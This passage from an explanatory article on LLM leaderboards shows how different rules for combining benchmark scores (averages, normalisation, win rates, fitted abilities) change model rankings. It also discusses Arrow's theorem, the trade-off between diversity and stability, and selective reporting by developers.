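| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 34 | 58 |
| C | 85 | 38 | 36 |

A has the highest plain average, but three reasonable changes each reverse the whole order.

| Method | A | B | C | Order |
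|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 55.0 | 54.0 | 53.0 | A, B, C |
| Knowledge rescaled so that guessing scores 0 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 51.3 | C, B, A |
| Mathematics counted twice | 48.75 | 49.0 | 49.25 | C, B, A |
| Instructions left out | 42.5 | 52.0 | 61.5 | C, B, A |

A leads C by 44 points on instructions. C leads A by 30 points on knowledge and 8 on mathematics, a total of 38, so A has the higher average. Rescaling the scores raises C's knowledge lead to 40 points and its total to 48, which puts C ahead. Counting mathematics twice without rescaling also puts C ahead, with a total of 46.

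The real leaderboard's order is more stable than this example's, except at the very top. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, about 97% of pairs of models kept their order and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. MMLU-Pro is almost redundant across the full range of models, but it affects the order of a few leaders with nearly equal averages.

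Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, the leader lost first place in 38% of trials, and 23 models came first at least once. When the weights were much closer to equal, the leader lost first place in 12%. This model ranked only 441st on MATH, which is still in the top tenth, but someone who needs help with mathematics might expect the "best model" to rank much higher.

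*Position* (2026) recommends publishing three figures alongside the average: how often the leader wins on individual tasks, the size of its lead, and a breakdown point, which is low when the lead depends on a few tasks. Readers would have spotted PHI-4-Hindi's case immediately from these figures, although the figures don't distinguish a faulty test from a real weakness.

### Rules for combining scores

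Every rule for combining scores makes an assumption about what they mean. The table applies four common rules to models A, B and C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 55.0 | 54.0 | 53.0 | A point is worth the same on every benchmark |
| Mean of normalised scores | 50.0 | 50.7 | 51.3 | The distance from guessing to a perfect score is worth the same on every benchmark |
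| Harmonic mean | 46.9 | 49.2 | 45.6 | Strength in one area only partly makes up for weakness in another |
| Win rate | 33% | 50% | 67% | Only the order on each benchmark matters |

The arithmetic mean also favours progress where it is easy, even when scores are normalised for guessing. If ten points on one benchmark take a week's work and ten points on another take a year's, both raise the average by the same amount.

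The harmonic mean ranks B first because B has no very low score. It suits a user who needs a model to be competent at everything, but it fails when any score is zero. Yi-Coder-9B-Chat, for example, did slightly worse than chance on GPQA, so its normalised score there is 0, and its harmonic mean would also be 0 without an adjustment like the one in BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins, across all benchmarks. Average rank gives the same order when there are no ties. Both avoid unequal scales, but they treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 40. C comes first because it wins two of the three benchmarks, and its 44-point deficit on the third counts as a single loss to A.

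### A fitted ability

Another approach is to estimate one underlying ability from all the scores. With Federiakin's factor, each benchmark's weight is proportional to its loading divided by the variance that the factor leaves unexplained. If scores are adjusted to have equal spread, BBH would get 53% of the weight, MMLU-Pro 35% and the other four together 12%. Sha and Zhao regard including both BBH and MMLU-Pro as double counting, whereas in factor analysis their agreement counts as a sign of accuracy. These weights suit a score meant to measure what the benchmarks have in common, but not one meant to cover several abilities.

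Ranking models by Hardy and colleagues' measure of general ability gave an order similar to the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the forty or so in the top 1% kept its place. They conclude that the top positions are sensitive to noise. Noise is probably part of the explanation, but a model could also drop because its lead came from real skill in mathematics or instruction following, which the measure leaves out.

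The Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI applies the idea to models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying formula:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^−α_b(C_m − D_b))

This has the same form as the item response formula, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b is its slope. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Their capability estimates were then 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, which imply WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and the same slope, the scores would be 38% and 63%. The same difference in capability can therefore produce a small gap on an easy test and a large gap on a harder one, which a plain average doesn't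 account for. The published index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures everything a model can do. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their formula explained 71% of the variation on average. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

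As an outside check, they compared capability with the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length, and GPQA Diamond scores explained 75%. This is encouraging, but capability and task length have both risen steadily over time, which makes a close fit easier to achieve.

### Arrow's theorem

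Rules that use only rankings have a limitation that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved for elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply it to benchmarks by treating each benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. No rule based only on rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

- No single benchmark always decides the result.
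- If every benchmark ranks one model above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two models depends only on how each benchmark orders those two, so adding a third model cannot change it.
- The rule works for every possible set of rankings, with at least three benchmarks and three models.

An example from Zhang and Hardt shows that the win rate fails the third condition. Nine benchmarks rank models P, Q and R, and then a fourth model, S, is added.

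| Number of benchmarks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie, with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons, and R has 7. Adding S puts Q ahead of P by 19 wins to 16 out of 27, because Q beats S on all nine benchmarks and P beats S on only six. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for P, a slip that does not affect the order.) Adding S does not change the order of P and Q on any benchmark, and P still beats Q on six of the nine.

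Counting head-to-head wins instead doesn't help. P beats Q on six benchmarks, Q beats R on seven and R beats P on five, so each loses to one of the others on a majority of benchmarks, and the wins don't produce a ranking.

The theorem does not apply to an average of scores, because an average uses the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. Adding a model to the leaderboard leaves the other models' averages unchanged. However, averaging assumes that gaps on different benchmarks are comparable. A fitted ability is less stable than an average, because new models change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks and so can change the abilities of models already on the list.

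The theorem also requires the rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but real benchmarks mostly rank models similarly. Economists have found restricted sets of rankings for which majority voting never goes in circles, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses this work to argue that benchmarking has more room for good rules than the theorem suggests. Circles are most likely among models of similar strength with different specialities, which is often true of the leading models.

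### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily rankings change in practice. Their measure of diversity is

W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

for n tasks and m models. Σ is found by adding up each model's ranks across the tasks, then summing the squared differences between these totals and their mean. W is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically. For models A, B and C above, the rank totals are 7, 6 and 5, so Σ is 2 and W is 0.89.

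They compared each suite's diversity with the largest shift in ranking that an irrelevant change could cause. For suites that average scores, they gave some questions in a task random answer keys. This should keep the models in the same order on the task but shrink the gaps between them, which reduces the task's effective weight. For suites that use win rates, they added weaker models. Across seven suites of the first kind and eleven of the second, more diverse suites were less stable. No suite combined diversity and stability better than a straight line between a suite that repeats one task and a suite of random rankings.

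Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. If all tasks rank the models the same way, changing the weights can't alter the overall ranking, and the weights matter more as the tasks' rankings diverge. Zhang and Hardt also searched for the most damaging changes, so their figures describe the worst case. Sha and Zhao's random weights are a better guide to ordinary disagreements about weights, and under them the leader usually kept its place.

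Diverse benchmarks are still desirable in a suite meant to cover several abilities. Removing IFEval would make the leaderboard's ranking more stable, but mainly by ignoring instruction following, which many users care about.

### Missing scores and selective reporting

Averages are comparable only if every model has a score on every benchmark. If C's developer published only its knowledge and mathematics scores, C would average 61.5 and appear well ahead of A, which averages 55. The Open LLM Leaderboard avoided this problem by running all six tests itself.

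The data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index are much less complete. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible combinations, even after leaving out models with three or fewer scores. Their formula can estimate a model's capability from whichever tests it took. This works if the missing scores would fit the same pattern, but if developers mostly withhold bad results, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running some of the tests itself. Zhang and Hardt mention a method by Himmi and colleagues that combines incomplete rankings, but it too can use only published results.

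A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, using data on about 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test several versions privately and withhold the results they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score among them would be about two standard errors too high through luck. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of the gain from picking the best would have been real.

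Private testing also gave companies more data to learn from. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They recommend that the Arena publish every result permanently and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained that its models appeared there too rarely. This gives them a stake in the outcome, which they disclose.

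Open LLM Leaderboard users could do something similar without private access because the questions and scoring code were public. A developer could test dozens of merged models independently and submit the one with the highest average. The leaderboard has no record of the discarded versions.

### The case for a single score

Hugging Face started the leaderboard because its researchers could not reproduce developers' published results. Developers often released no code and chose prompts that suited their models. The leaderboard clearly improved on this by testing every model on the same questions under the same settings. More than 2 million people visited it in the ten months before the second version opened.

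Fixing the rule in advance also limits cherry-picking. Six benchmarks can be combined in 63 ways, from a single test to all six, and a developer who chooses after seeing the scores can usually find a flattering combination. Publishing the benchmarks and their weights before anyone submits a model removes that choice and applies the same weights to every model, though the weights may be arbitrary.

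An average is also easy to use. Most people who visit a leaderboard want a shortlist from thousands of models, and an average serves that purpose fairly well, because dropping a benchmark or switching to a fitted ability leaves most strong models near the top. It is less suited to choosing between the models on the shortlist, and even Hugging Face advises readers to do that by looking at the benchmarks closest to their own use, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA for knowledge.
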